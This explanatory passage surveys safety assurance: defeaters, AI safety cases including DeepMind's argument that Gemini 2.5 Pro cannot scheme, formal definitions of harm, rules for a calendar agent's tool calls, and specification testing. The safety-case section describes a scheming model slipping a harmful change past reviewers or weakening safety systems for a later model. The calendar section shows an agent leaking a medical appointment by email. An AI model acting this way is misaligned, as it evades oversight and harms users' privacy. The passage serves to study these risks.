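Bloomfield and Rushby accept that bias is a natural concern. They consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but such reviews usually happen only periodically and mostly near the end. *Assurance 2.0* therefore adds defeaters, counterclaims and counter-cases that authors can use as they write. These make it harder for an honest author to overlook a problem. They would have helped less with the Nimrod safety case, whose author knew which hazards were open and whose independent adviser had not read the reports.

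Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", writing them in-house, and making them short and easy to understand. He also argued for a culture in which people routinely ask "What if?" and "Can you prove it?" Keeping the documents short may conflict with searching thoroughly for defeaters, since every recorded doubt and answer adds length. *DesCert* points out that if a case covered every possible source of failure in full, no evaluator would have the resources to find all its flaws. A workable compromise is to keep the full list of defeaters for specialists and put the unresolved ones on the first page, where the person signing has to see them.

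### Language models that generate defeaters

Thinking of defeaters takes experience and imagination, so researchers have tried giving the job to language models. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) tested this on two systems. Initial results showed that models could find defeaters experts had already identified, as well as feasible ones nobody had foreseen. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) tested that model, now long out of date, on the same task.

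Two systems are too few to show how many serious doubts a model would miss on a third. An auditor would also want to know what share of a model's proposals are worth reading. If a model proposes 200 defeaters and an engineer needs 15 minutes to assess each one, reviewing the list takes 50 hours, however many serious problems it contains. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) concerns software that would judge the quality of such defeaters.

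More defeaters would probably not have saved XV230, because its engineers had already logged many unresolved hazards and the people who accepted the safety case did not read about them. A language model might have helped more by going through BAE's reports before the handover meetings and listing every hazard whose entry ended in a recommendation for further work.

### Safety cases for AI models

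AI developers have begun to write safety cases as well. Each depends on a list of threats, and legislation can supply part of that list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers catastrophic risks as defined in the TFAIA and systemic risks as defined in the EU AI Act. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models used only inside the company, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. The legal definitions give an auditor a clear boundary to check, but a harm outside both will not be on the list unless OpenAI adds it for another reason.

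Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Let *K* mean that the model causes severe harm in this way, *S* that it is as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and *A* that it has enough situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is in. The argument has two premises:

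*K* ⟹ *S* ∧ *A*, and ¬*S* ∨ ¬*A*.

Together the premises entail ¬*K*. The evidence for the second premise comes from testing the model on tasks that require stealth or situational awareness. The first premise has the same role as "the log is complete" in the Nimrod tree, because it excludes every route to severe harm that doesn't require both abilities.

Six outside reviewers examined this argument using Assurance 2.0, each working about one day a week for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the argument's clarity but challenges its first premise by citing two disasters in which ordinary checks failed to stop a single bad change, even though no stealth was involved. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed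 faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

These examples rebut the safety case's supporting claim that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. They are weaker evidence against the first premise itself, because both were accidents, whereas a model that planned such a change would have to avoid arousing suspicion. But the model might not need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to get one harmful change past a reviewer.

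The reviewers also found gaps in the list of threats. Google DeepMind's safety framework covers three categories of risk: misuse, AI that speeds up AI research, and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). None of these clearly includes a person misusing a model that is also scheming. The framework also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or from interactions among many AI systems, though Google DeepMind researchers have written about both elsewhere. The reviewers added a route to harm in which one model weakens the company's safety systems and a later model exploits the weakness. A safety case that assesses each model separately could miss this, just as one that assesses each hazard separately can miss a combination. The reviewers recommend that outsiders look for such gaps by writing their own list of routes to harm and comparing it with the developer's.

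They also want every safety case to state how long it is valid and what evidence would invalidate it. This is urgent for an AI model because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence keeps the model safe, such as situational awareness, which would make it more useful. An argument that was sound for Gemini 2.5 Pro may not hold for its successor, just as thirty years of safe flying was weak evidence for the safety of Nimrods that had since gained new refuelling equipment.

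The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case when deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. The document also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Of their two counterexamples, only the CrowdStrike failure meets this threshold, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million.

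## Formal definitions of harm tested against problem cases

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had to choose their own threshold for "severe harm". "Harm" alone is also hard to define, and a property such as "the system never harms anyone" forbids only what its definition of harm includes. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal definition of harm in an appendix and call it an appealing starting point for an AI system's safety specification.

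Philosophers test formal definitions of harm on an established list of difficult cases, most of them short and far-fetched, and this list serves as a catalogue of harm scenarios. A safety property based on a definition has a gap if the definition misses a harmful case, because the property then permits it. If the definition covers harmless cases, the property forbids them too, and in the worst case no useful system can satisfy it.

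### The counterfactual comparative account

On the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person exactly when that person would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) calls this the most widely accepted definition. According to *Harm* (de Villiers-Botha, 2017), the philosopher Ben Bradley considers it the most plausible definition available but fatally flawed, because it fails in cases of preemption and omission.

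Preemption happens when one cause does damage that another cause was about to do anyway. In Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack hadn't, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. On this account, the heart attack therefore did not harm him, yet most people think a fatal heart attack obviously harms its victim. Neil Feit defends the account in *How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits* (2022) by appealing to plural harm, the idea that several events can harm someone together. Batman would be alive if neither event had happened, so the two together harmed him. But this counts the cannonball among the causes of harm, even though Batman was already dead when it hit him.

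A property based on the simple account would let a system kill anyone who was about to die from another cause. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake just before rebels would have killed everyone there.

In Bradley's example of omission, or failure to benefit, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to do him a favour. Justin Klocksiem, another defender of the account, separates the claim that there is harm from the claim that someone did harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) dispute this proposal in *Doing Harm*. Feit accepts the verdict that Batman harmed Robin and gives harm a smaller role in ethics. *Feit on the normative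 importance of harm* (2023) rejects this defence. An engineer cannot easily accept the verdict, because a system would then violate "never harm anyone" whenever it could have done someone a favour and didn't.

Klocksiem counts Derek Parfit's non-identity problem among five serious objections in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012). Suppose a woman has a temporary illness. If she conceives now, her child will have a painful lifelong condition but a life worth living. If she waits two months, she will have a healthy child, but a different one, because it will come from a different egg and sperm. She conceives now. Had she waited, the child she has would not have existed, and so would not have been better off. The counterfactual comparative account therefore implies that she harmed nobody.

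Many people think she did something wrong, but they disagree about whether it was harm. Some accept that she harmed nobody and look for another reason why the choice was wrong. Others drop the comparison. Elizabeth Harman, whom Richens and colleagues quote, holds that causing someone pain, disease or disability is enough to count as harm.

### Counterfactual harm and a default action

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual account into a measure that an algorithm can use. The harm done by an action is

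*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*(*ā*) = *y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)},

where the sum runs over every possible outcome *y*′. The symbols mean:

- *a* is the action taken, and *ā* is the default action to compare it with.
- *x* is the context, meaning relevant facts that the action cannot change, such as a patient's medical history.
- *y* is the outcome that occurred, and *Y*(*ā*) is the outcome that the default action would have produced.
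- P is the probability of that alternative outcome, given everything that actually happened. It comes from a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others.
- *U* is utility, a number for how good a result is for the person affected.

Taking the maximum with zero leaves out alternatives in which the person would have been worse off, so a benefit in one case cannot cancel a harm in another. Averaging *h* over the possible outcomes gives the action's expected harm.

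The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore have an 80% recovery rate. Utility is 1 for recovery and 0 for death, and the default action is no treatment, so the expected harm is the share of patients who die but would have lived untreated.

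Treatment 1 never kills anyone, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills patients who are allergic to it. In the model, 20% of patients are allergic, 50% would survive untreated, and these two traits are independent, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Treatment 2 also saves more of the patients who would otherwise have died:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80% | 80% |
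| Recover, but would have died untreated (expected benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have lived untreated (expected harm) | 0% | 10% |

Benefit minus harm is 30% for both treatments, which equals the rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that this equality always holds. An algorithm that uses only recovery rates therefore cannot distinguish between the treatments, although doctors would prefer the first.

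The figure of 10% assumes independence. The harm of treatment 2 would be zero if every allergic patient would have died without it, and 20% if every one of them would have lived. A clinical trial could not distinguish these cases, because no patient can be both treated and untreated. This also makes the definition awkward to use in a formal property. Records of a death after treatment 2 don't show whether the patient would otherwise have lived, so the world model has to include facts about each patient that nobody can observe directly, and a proof has to assume how common those facts are.

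Richens and colleagues make an algorithm averse to harm by subtracting λ*h* from its utility, where *h* is the harm and λ sets how much extra weight it receives. In a model of doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, choosing a dose below the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the improvement in symptoms. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actions, contexts and actual outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in the environment, even if the algorithm retrains.

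Whether Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs depends on the default action. If the default is that Batman keeps them, his action is the same as the default and the harm is zero. If Robin had already paid for the clubs in a shop, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him.

The formula misses harm in cases of preemption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. The formula gives zero harm, because Bob loses the clubs either way. Richens and colleagues therefore also define harm along selected causal paths. Here they exclude the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, so they compare what happened with a case in which Alice doesn't steal the clubs and Eve still does nothing. Bob keeps his clubs in that case, so Alice harmed him.

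The modeller has to decide when to leave out a path. In one case from Richens and colleagues, a thief steals $1 from Bob and thereby stops a better thief from taking $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob dead because Eve is about to torture him to death and Alice cannot stop her. The two cases have identical causal models, but the researchers judge that the thief harmed Bob and Alice did not. They get these verdicts by leaving out a path in the first case and including every path in the second.

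### Causation and a default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues wanted one definition for all such cases. They also use a causal model, which has a variable *O* for the outcome, a utility **u**(*o*) between 0 and 1 for each outcome *o*, and a default utility *d*, the level of welfare the person could normally expect.

The definition depends on a precise notion of causation. Let *X* be the variable for the event, *x* the value it actually took and *x*′ an alternative. Then *X* = *x* rather than *x*′ causes outcome *o* rather than a different outcome *o*′ when three conditions hold:

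- **AC1.** *X* = *x* and *O* = *o* both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set *W* of other variables, possibly empty, such that changing *X* to *x*′ while holding *W* at its actual values *w* would have produced *o*′.
- **AC3.** *X* includes nothing unnecessary. (It can stand for several events at once.)

The event harms a person when some alternative *x*′ satisfies both of these:

- **H1.** **u**(*o*) < *d*, so the person ends up below the default.
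- **H2.** *X* = *x* rather than *x*′ causes *o* rather than some *o*′, and **u**(*o*) < **u**(*o*′).

The harm is *strict* if, in addition:

- **H3.** **u**(*o*) ≤ **u**(*o*″), where *o*″ is the outcome that *x*′ would really have produced, with nothing held fixed.

For the heart attack, the model needs separate variables for the two possible causes of death. Let *S* mean that Batman dies of a heart attack and *K* that the cannonball kills him. *K* is false because he was already dead when the cannonball hit him. Holding *K* false and removing the heart attack leaves Batman alive, so AC2 is satisfied and the heart attack caused his death. If the default is being alive, H1 and H2 hold. H3 also holds, because if *K* is not held fixed, he would have died without the heart attack too, which is no better. The heart attack therefore strictly harmed him.

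In the golf clubs case, the default is Robin's welfare without the clubs. He is not below that default when Batman keeps them, so H1 fails and Batman does not harm him. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and Batman would harm him by keeping the clubs. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about not tipping a waiter, which is a harm in the United States but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip.

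In another problem case, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead. Its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over, but the crash is 8 seconds away, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him slightly. If it had done nothing, he would have been badly hurt. Suppose the model gives the car only those two options. If we hold fixed the fact that it did not hit the stationary car, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, the swerve strictly harmed him. The same car could therefore satisfy or violate a property that forbids only strict harm, depending on which options the engineers put in the model.

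Neither formal definition settles the non-identity case. Under Richens and colleagues' formula, with waiting as the default action, the harm is zero unless not existing is better than the child's life. It becomes positive if the modeller leaves out how the choice affects which child exists. The causal definition can also find harm, depending on the model. If the model has separate variables for whether this child exists and whether the mother is ill at conception, AC2 allows the first to stay fixed while the second changes. With good health as the default, conceiving now harmed the child, though it did not strictly harm the child if a life worth living is better than none. But this result relies on a comparison with the same child conceived two months later, who could not have existed.

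### Where the definitions disagree

The two groups have tested each other's definitions. Richens and colleagues changed the golf clubs case so that Eve is planning a robbery and would not dare rob anyone holding a golf club. Alice, unaware of this, keeps her clubs, and Eve robs Bob. Under the causal definition, Alice harmed Bob because he is worse off than in the default, where he is not robbed, and giving him the clubs would have prevented the robbery. Richens and colleagues consider this a false positive. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in an expanded version of their paper, accept that Alice harmed Bob. They treat harm as morally neutral, so keeping the clubs can harm Bob without making Alice blameworthy, just as a forest fire can harm people.

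Richens and colleagues also describe a case in which Bob is robbed and a kind colleague reimburses him. Bob ends up with as much money as he had before, so H1 fails and the theft does not count as harming him. Richens and colleagues object that stealing is harmful even if someone else repays the victim. Beckers and colleagues again reply that this confuses harm with blame.

In the objection from the other direction, a doctor prescribes a standard, reliable drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow the standard guidelines, the doctor took the default action and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline, and that the right baseline here is no treatment. Beckers and colleagues respond that this gives no rule for choosing a baseline, but they give no general method for choosing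 the default utility either.

| Case | Usual judgement | Counterfactual account | Counterfactual harm (Richens) | Causal definition (Beckers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, then cannonball | Harm | No harm | Harm only if the path through the cannonball is left out | Strict harm |
| Batman keeps the golf clubs | No harm | Harm | No harm if keeping them is the default | No harm if having none is the default |
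| Child with a painful condition who would not otherwise exist | Disputed | No harm | No harm, unless the effect on who exists is left out | Depends on the variables in the model |
| Theft of $1 prevents a theft of $2 | Harm | No harm | Harm, with one path left out | Harm, not strict |
| Shooting prevents death by torture | Disputed | No harm | No harm, with all paths included | Harm, not strict |
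| Keeping the clubs lets a robber strike | Disputed | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| Refunded theft | Disputed | No harm | Harm, with one path left out | No harm |
| Allergic reaction to a standard drug | Harm | Harm | Harm if no treatment is the default | Harm |

Both formal definitions do better than the simple account on the first two rows, but this is partly because they have more adjustable inputs. A modeller who can choose the default, the variables and the paths after reading the case can reach almost any verdict, so the test means little.

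### How to search for a counterexample

An auditor can use the philosophers' method on any definition in a specification, including definitions of "deception" or "consent". For harm, it works like this:

1. Fix the inputs, such as the default and the list of options, and write down the reason for each choice before looking at the cases.
2. Take a plain case of harm that meets the definition, such as a fatal shooting, and find the feature that makes it count. On the simple account, it is that the victim would otherwise have lived.
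3. Change the story to remove that feature while keeping the injury. Adding a second gunman, who would have fired a moment later, does this.
4. Ask several informed people separately whether the victim was still harmed. If they agree that he was, the definition has a gap.
5. Decide whether to revise the definition or the judgement. After any revision, go through all the earlier cases again.

To find harmless acts that a definition wrongly counts as harm, the auditor constructs cases that satisfy the definition but involve no injury. The golf clubs story is one such case, since Robin would have been better off with the clubs but has lost nothing.

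The last step needs a reason that applies beyond the case at hand. Adding a default revised the definition in a way that handles unpaid gifts, tips and prepaid goods alike. Beckers and colleagues instead revised the judgement about the robbery, explaining that people confuse harm with blame. This explanation is plausible but could be used to excuse nearly any unwelcome verdict. An auditor should ask people about harm and blame separately and check whether the answers differ.

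If informed people still disagree about a case, no definition can match all their judgments. Under the approach of Beckers and colleagues, a dispute over euthanasia, for example, becomes a dispute about the right default, which they consider an advantage. A specification still needs a single default, so someone has to choose it and be named as responsible for the choice.

### Does the patching ever end?

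Bradley concluded in 2012 that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved concepts. Later work gives him some support. Immerman tried to solve the problem of preemption by comparing an act with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing to the victim, but *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025) gives new counterexamples to this proposal. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* rejects both the counterfactual and the causal accounts and proposes another.

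*The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* traces several families of counterexample to a single mistake, judging every act by the same criterion. It instead compares acts only with the alternatives relevant in the situation. Explaining several families of counterexample together is better evidence of progress than adding an exception for one case, but an engineer using the account must still specify which alternatives are relevant.

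Engineers could follow Bradley's advice by dropping the word "harm" and forbidding specific outcomes, such as a patient's death. This removes the dispute about what would have happened otherwise, but a rule that no patient may die after treatment would forbid both treatments in the example above, including treatment 1, which never kills anyone. To permit treatment 1, the rule would have to distinguish deaths the treatment causes from deaths it fails to prevent, which brings back much of the original problem.

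According to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh argues that the trouble extends to ordinary cases, because in most of them it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off otherwise. Peet and Pitcovski (2022) reach a similar conclusion from physics in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*. If physical processes involve chance, the standard approach to counterfactuals implies that any event could count as anything from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. A causal model avoids this by assigning a probability to each alternative outcome, but the model's builder has to supply those probabilities, so an auditor should list them as assumptions.

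Statisticians have a separate dispute about whether to use such comparisons at all. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three options for latent tuberculosis, with invented figures:

| Option | Results, from worse to better |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
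| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 recover without side effects |

In this example, death is the worst result, followed by extensive resistance, multidrug resistance, latent disease, recovery with side effects, and recovery without them. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. A clinic that switches whenever a new drug helps at least as many people as it harms could therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones. Each switch passes the test, but the overall change fails it because weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment.

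Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities instead, which always gives a consistent ranking. Part of the problem is that their test counts how many patients are harmed, not how badly. If the six results are scored from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5, so expected benefit equals expected harm in every comparison under Richens and colleagues' measure. The clinic also changes its baseline with each switch. An auditor can prevent that by requiring every update of a system to be compared with the same default as well as with the previous version.

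Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn went further in 2023 and called the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies with axioms under which preferences about counterfactual outcomes are coherent, and argues that statisticians should not tell decision-makers which utilities to hold. Even if these preferences are coherent, a trial still cannot provide all the data they depend on. AI researchers still use the counterfactual definition. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures how much harm an AI system expects a decision to cause, relative to a default decision, and shows that outsiders can infer this only approximately from the system's behaviour.

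## A calendar agent traced from possible harms to enforceable rules

A developer can avoid much of the dispute over "harm" by listing specific losses and writing a rule against each. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this for an AI agent, a language model that manages a calendar by calling tools, which are functions in other software. The example is small enough for an auditor to check every link from harm to rule.

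### From stakeholders to two rules

After each edit to the calendar, the agent looks for clashes and resolves them. It has three tools: `list_events` shows all events with their details, `update_event` changes an event, and `send_email` sends a message. In the paper's example, a user adds a noon appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The user agrees to move the meeting to 3 pm. The agent moves it and, without any attack or tool malfunction, mentions the medical appointment in an email to the user's colleagues.

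Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA, the hazard analysis method from the reactor case. They list stakeholders, ask what each one values, turn each value into a loss, decide which losses matter enough to address, and write requirements. They then turn the requirements into specifications that software can check.

| Step | Privacy | Notification |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | The user | Other people at the event |
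| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
| Requirement | Notification emails contain only essential event details, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | After updating an event, the agent promptly notifies all other attendees |
| Specification | Event details are private to non-attendees, information derived from them is at least as private, and no email contains data private to its recipient. Users may confirm privacy labels | One email to every attendee directly follows each call to `update_event` |

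The privacy specification is an information-flow rule, which limits where data may go. The notification specification is a temporal rule, which limits the order of events. Both replace vague words such as "promptly" with things a program can observe.

In the proposed design, software outside the language model intercepts every tool call before it runs. Depending on the rule, it blocks the call, allows it, requires a further call, or asks the user to confirm. To apply the rules, the software needs labels on the data, such as "private" or "public". Doshi and colleagues propose that tools supply these labels through an extended version of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

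### What the Alloy check leaves out

Doshi and colleagues tested the design in Alloy, a tool that searches a logical model for counterexamples. They wrote each hazard as a true-or-false condition, such as `private_leak`, which is true if private data reaches an unauthorised tool. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found runs in which private data ended up in an outside email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found no violations. It still found safe runs in which the agent moves an event and emails the participants, so the rules had not blocked everything.

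The search is exhaustive but bounded. An Alloy user sets a maximum number of steps and of objects, such as events and people, and Alloy examines every combination within those limits. It does not examine a run that needs one more step or one more attendee. The paper does not state the limits used. Suppose, for example, that the calendar does not store privacy labels. The agent could then leak the appointment by email in five calls:

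1. It lists the events and reads the appointment's title.
2. It moves Bob's meeting and copies the title into the meeting's description.
3. It emails Bob only the new time.
4. It lists the events again, and the title now looks like an ordinary detail of Bob's meeting.
5. It emails Bob the description.

A search limited to four calls would miss this email. Bounded checks are useful because many design errors show up in small examples, but such checks do not prove that a property holds for runs of every length.

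A proof that covers runs of any length may be feasible here. If the software checks every email against its recipient's permissions, and the labels are always right, then no leaking email can go out however long the agent runs. The proof would have to show that every possible call keeps the labels right. This is the same kind of argument as in the collision-avoidance case, where no permitted advisory could lead out of the set *W*.

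A larger bound would not reveal a hazard that nobody had written down. For example, a run that ruins an important meeting without leaking anything leaves `private_leak` false.

### An audit of the two rules

The audit below applies the traceability matrix from the driving case, a table of scenarios and properties, to Doshi and colleagues' two specifications. The audit is not part of their paper. Besides delayed news, they warn that the agent could wrongly move high-priority meetings, overwrite or delete critical events, or disclose sensitive details in emails. Each row gives an invented run that causes the harm, and the last row adds a leak that does not involve email.

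| Harm | A run that causes it | Privacy rule | Notification rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive details in an email | The agent moves Bob's meeting and emails him the title of the medical appointment | Forbids it | Permits it |
| Attendees not told | The agent moves a meeting, then starts on another event without emailing anyone | Permits it | Forbids it |
| Important meeting moved | The agent moves a board meeting to 3 am on Sunday and emails every attendee the new time | Permits it | Permits it |
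| Event overwritten | The agent replaces a meeting's agenda with one line and emails every attendee | Permits it | Permits it |
| Event deleted | The agent blanks every field of an event that has no other attendees | Permits it | Permits it |
| Sensitive details in the calendar | The agent copies the appointment's title into the description of Bob's meeting and emails him only the new time | Permits it | Permits it |

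Neither rule prevents the agent from wrongly moving, overwriting or deleting an event. The notification rule helps a little with the board meeting, because someone who reads the email may object. It doesn't help when the agent wipes a private event, since there is nobody to email. The agent has no deletion tool, so it can wipe an event only if `update_event` accepts blank fields.

The leak through the calendar is easier to overlook. The loss was "private information leaks", but the requirement covers only notification emails, and the specification restricts only `send_email`. If Bob can see the meeting's description, he learns about the appointment anyway. An auditor who compares the specification only with the requirement will find that they match and miss this gap, so the specification must also be compared with the loss.

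An extra rule that lets `update_event` change only an event's start and end times would close three of the four gaps, but it would also stop the agent from canceling meetings or adding notes. For the board meeting, the software could ask the user before moving any event marked as high priority. This would require a priority label, which is not one of the three labels that Doshi and colleagues want every tool to supply, but their scheme lets developers add others.

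The notification rule also needs more detail. If the agent removes Bob from a meeting, "every attendee" could mean the list before or after the change, and if it means the list after, nobody tells Bob. If the agent crashes straight after an update, it makes no forbidden call, but the email never goes out. A deadline, like the 30 seconds within which the fire pump must start, would make the missing email a definite violation. Software that can only block calls still couldn't supply that email, so the enforcement software would also need to be able to send one.

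These gaps are in a five-page paper that presents a vision with preliminary results, so they are not mistakes in a finished product. The paper describes the two requirements as ones an analyst "might arrive at". The method also lets analysts decide that a loss is not important enough to address. Doshi and colleagues plan to build the software that intercepts calls and to measure how many risky interactions it covers.

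### When the labels are wrong

By default, the privacy rule allows only an event's attendees to know its details, so the software can block the email about the appointment without understanding what the title means. A language model screening emails for sensitive content would have to recognise that the title was sensitive.

But if the calendar tool wrongly tags the title "public", the email passes every check and Bob reads about the appointment. This is the same kind of failure as the storage tank's stuck sensor, and the auditor should record it as a gap. Doshi and colleagues allow the tag "unsure", which makes the software ask the user, but this helps only if whatever assigns the tag can detect when it is uncertain. They expect tags from a company's own tools to be trustworthy and suggest certifying tools from elsewhere.

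Labels also have to follow information through the language model, which usually rewords what it reads. If the model writes that the user "has a medical commitment", that sentence should have the same privacy label as the appointment. The cautious approach is to give everything the model writes the labels of everything it has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless.

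The calendar agent would have this problem. Doshi and colleagues mention a conservative policy that blocks all email after a call to `list_events`. The agent normally has to list events to find a clash, so this policy would stop it from sending the emails that the notification rule requires. Doshi and colleagues also suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

Even that may not satisfy a strict reading of the privacy rule. The agent moved Bob's meeting because of the appointment, so the new time is derived from private information and reveals that the user is busy at noon. Under this reading, the rule forbids telling Bob the new time without the user's confirmation. The Alloy model contains safe runs with rescheduling emails, so it presumably does not count this kind of influence.

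*Sightline* (2026) tries to track influence more precisely by estimating which inputs actually flow into a tool call and dropping the labels of the rest. In a test with a small open model as the agent, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. A developer who uses such an estimate gets a more useful agent but can no longer claim that the privacy rule always holds.

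### Counting the wrong behaviours that a specification accepts

An auditor can test any specification by checking it against deliberately wrong behaviours and counting how many it accepts. The calendar rules accept four of the six harmful runs in the table above. Researchers who verify programs have automated this kind of test because a program verifier does not reject a specification for requiring too little. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a verifier accepts even an empty specification.

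Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, but its specification requires only that the result be at least as large as both inputs. A correct function satisfies this, so the proof succeeds. But for inputs 2 and 3, the specification also accepts 1,000. The table shows how four specifications treat five wrong answers for those inputs.

| The result must be | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Score |
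|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 0, 2, 4, 5, 1,000 | None | 0/5 |
| At least as large as both inputs | 4, 5, 1,000 | 0, 2 | 2/5 |
| Equal to one of the inputs | 2 | 0, 4, 5, 1,000 | 4/5 |
| At least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them | None | 0, 2, 4, 5, 1,000 | 5/5 |

The score depends on which wrong answers the tester tries. If the tester had tried only 0, 1 and 2, the specification that accepts 1,000 would have scored 100%. A specification that rejects every answer, including the correct 3, would also score 100%, so the tester also has to check that the specification accepts correct answers.

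Another approach is to plant faults in the program and see whether the proof then fails. *MutDafny* (2025) did this for 794 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It generated 118,458 faulty versions, called mutants, and the specifications caught 82% of them on average. Of the 284 surviving mutants examined by hand, only 77 pointed to a weak specification, while 157 behaved exactly like the original program and 50 were inconclusive. An auditor therefore cannot treat every surviving mutant as a gap in the specification. *DafnyCert* (2026) tries to save some of this work by separately certifying that a specification is strong or that it is weak, since a failed proof of strength may mean only that the verifier could not find a proof.

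### SpecRL

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, used the count of rejected wrong answers to train language models to write better specifications. They began with Dafny programs whose specifications they had removed. For each program, they built a set of tests:

1. A language model proposes about five inputs.
2. The program runs on each input, which gives the actual output.
3. A language model proposes about three wrong outputs for each input, chosen to get past a weak specification.

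Removing duplicates and failures left 58,256 tests for 5,002 programs, at a cost of about $250. During training, a model writes a specification and receives a score between 0 and 1. The model gets 0.05 for readable code, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if the verifier proves that the program meets the specification, and up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects. Trivial specifications score zero.

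They tested the trained models on 232 longer programs from programming contests. With eight attempts per program, a model with 7 billion parameters produced at least one version that passed the verifier for 16.8% of programs, up from 11.2% before this training. The share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 21.4% to 27.0%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1, now an old model, passed the verifier on 22.8% of programs and rejected 26.3% of wrong outputs. Most of the programs still had no verified specification, so the results are better evidence for the training signal than for relying on this model.

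When Huang and colleagues removed the points for verification in a smaller model, its specifications rejected more wrong outputs (29.4%, up from 22.2%), but the verifier could prove that the program satisfied them in fewer cases than before any of this training.

One program, `findItem`, reports whether a list contains a given name. Its dataset specification required only that a reported match be real, so the program could satisfy it by never reporting a match. That specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs. A rival training method gives full reward to any specification provably at least as strong as the dataset's, and it produced one that rejected five. SpecRL's specification rejected all eight. An auditor who uses an existing specification as the standard can also inherit its gaps.

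A specification that rejects every test may still be incomplete. Each program has about 12 tests. If they were a random sample of wrong outputs, a specification that rejected all 12 could still, at 95% confidence, accept up to 22% of wrong outputs. But a language model picked the tests to expose likely weaknesses, so this calculation doesn't give the real figure.

### Why these scores do not measure human intent

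SpecRL treats an output as wrong if the program does not produce it. Suppose a function meant to return the larger of two numbers mistakenly returns the smaller. For 2 and 3 it returns 2, so the test set treats 3 as a wrong output. The specification with the best score then requires the smaller number. Huang and colleagues state explicitly that they score how tightly a specification describes the program and do not infer intent that is absent from the code.

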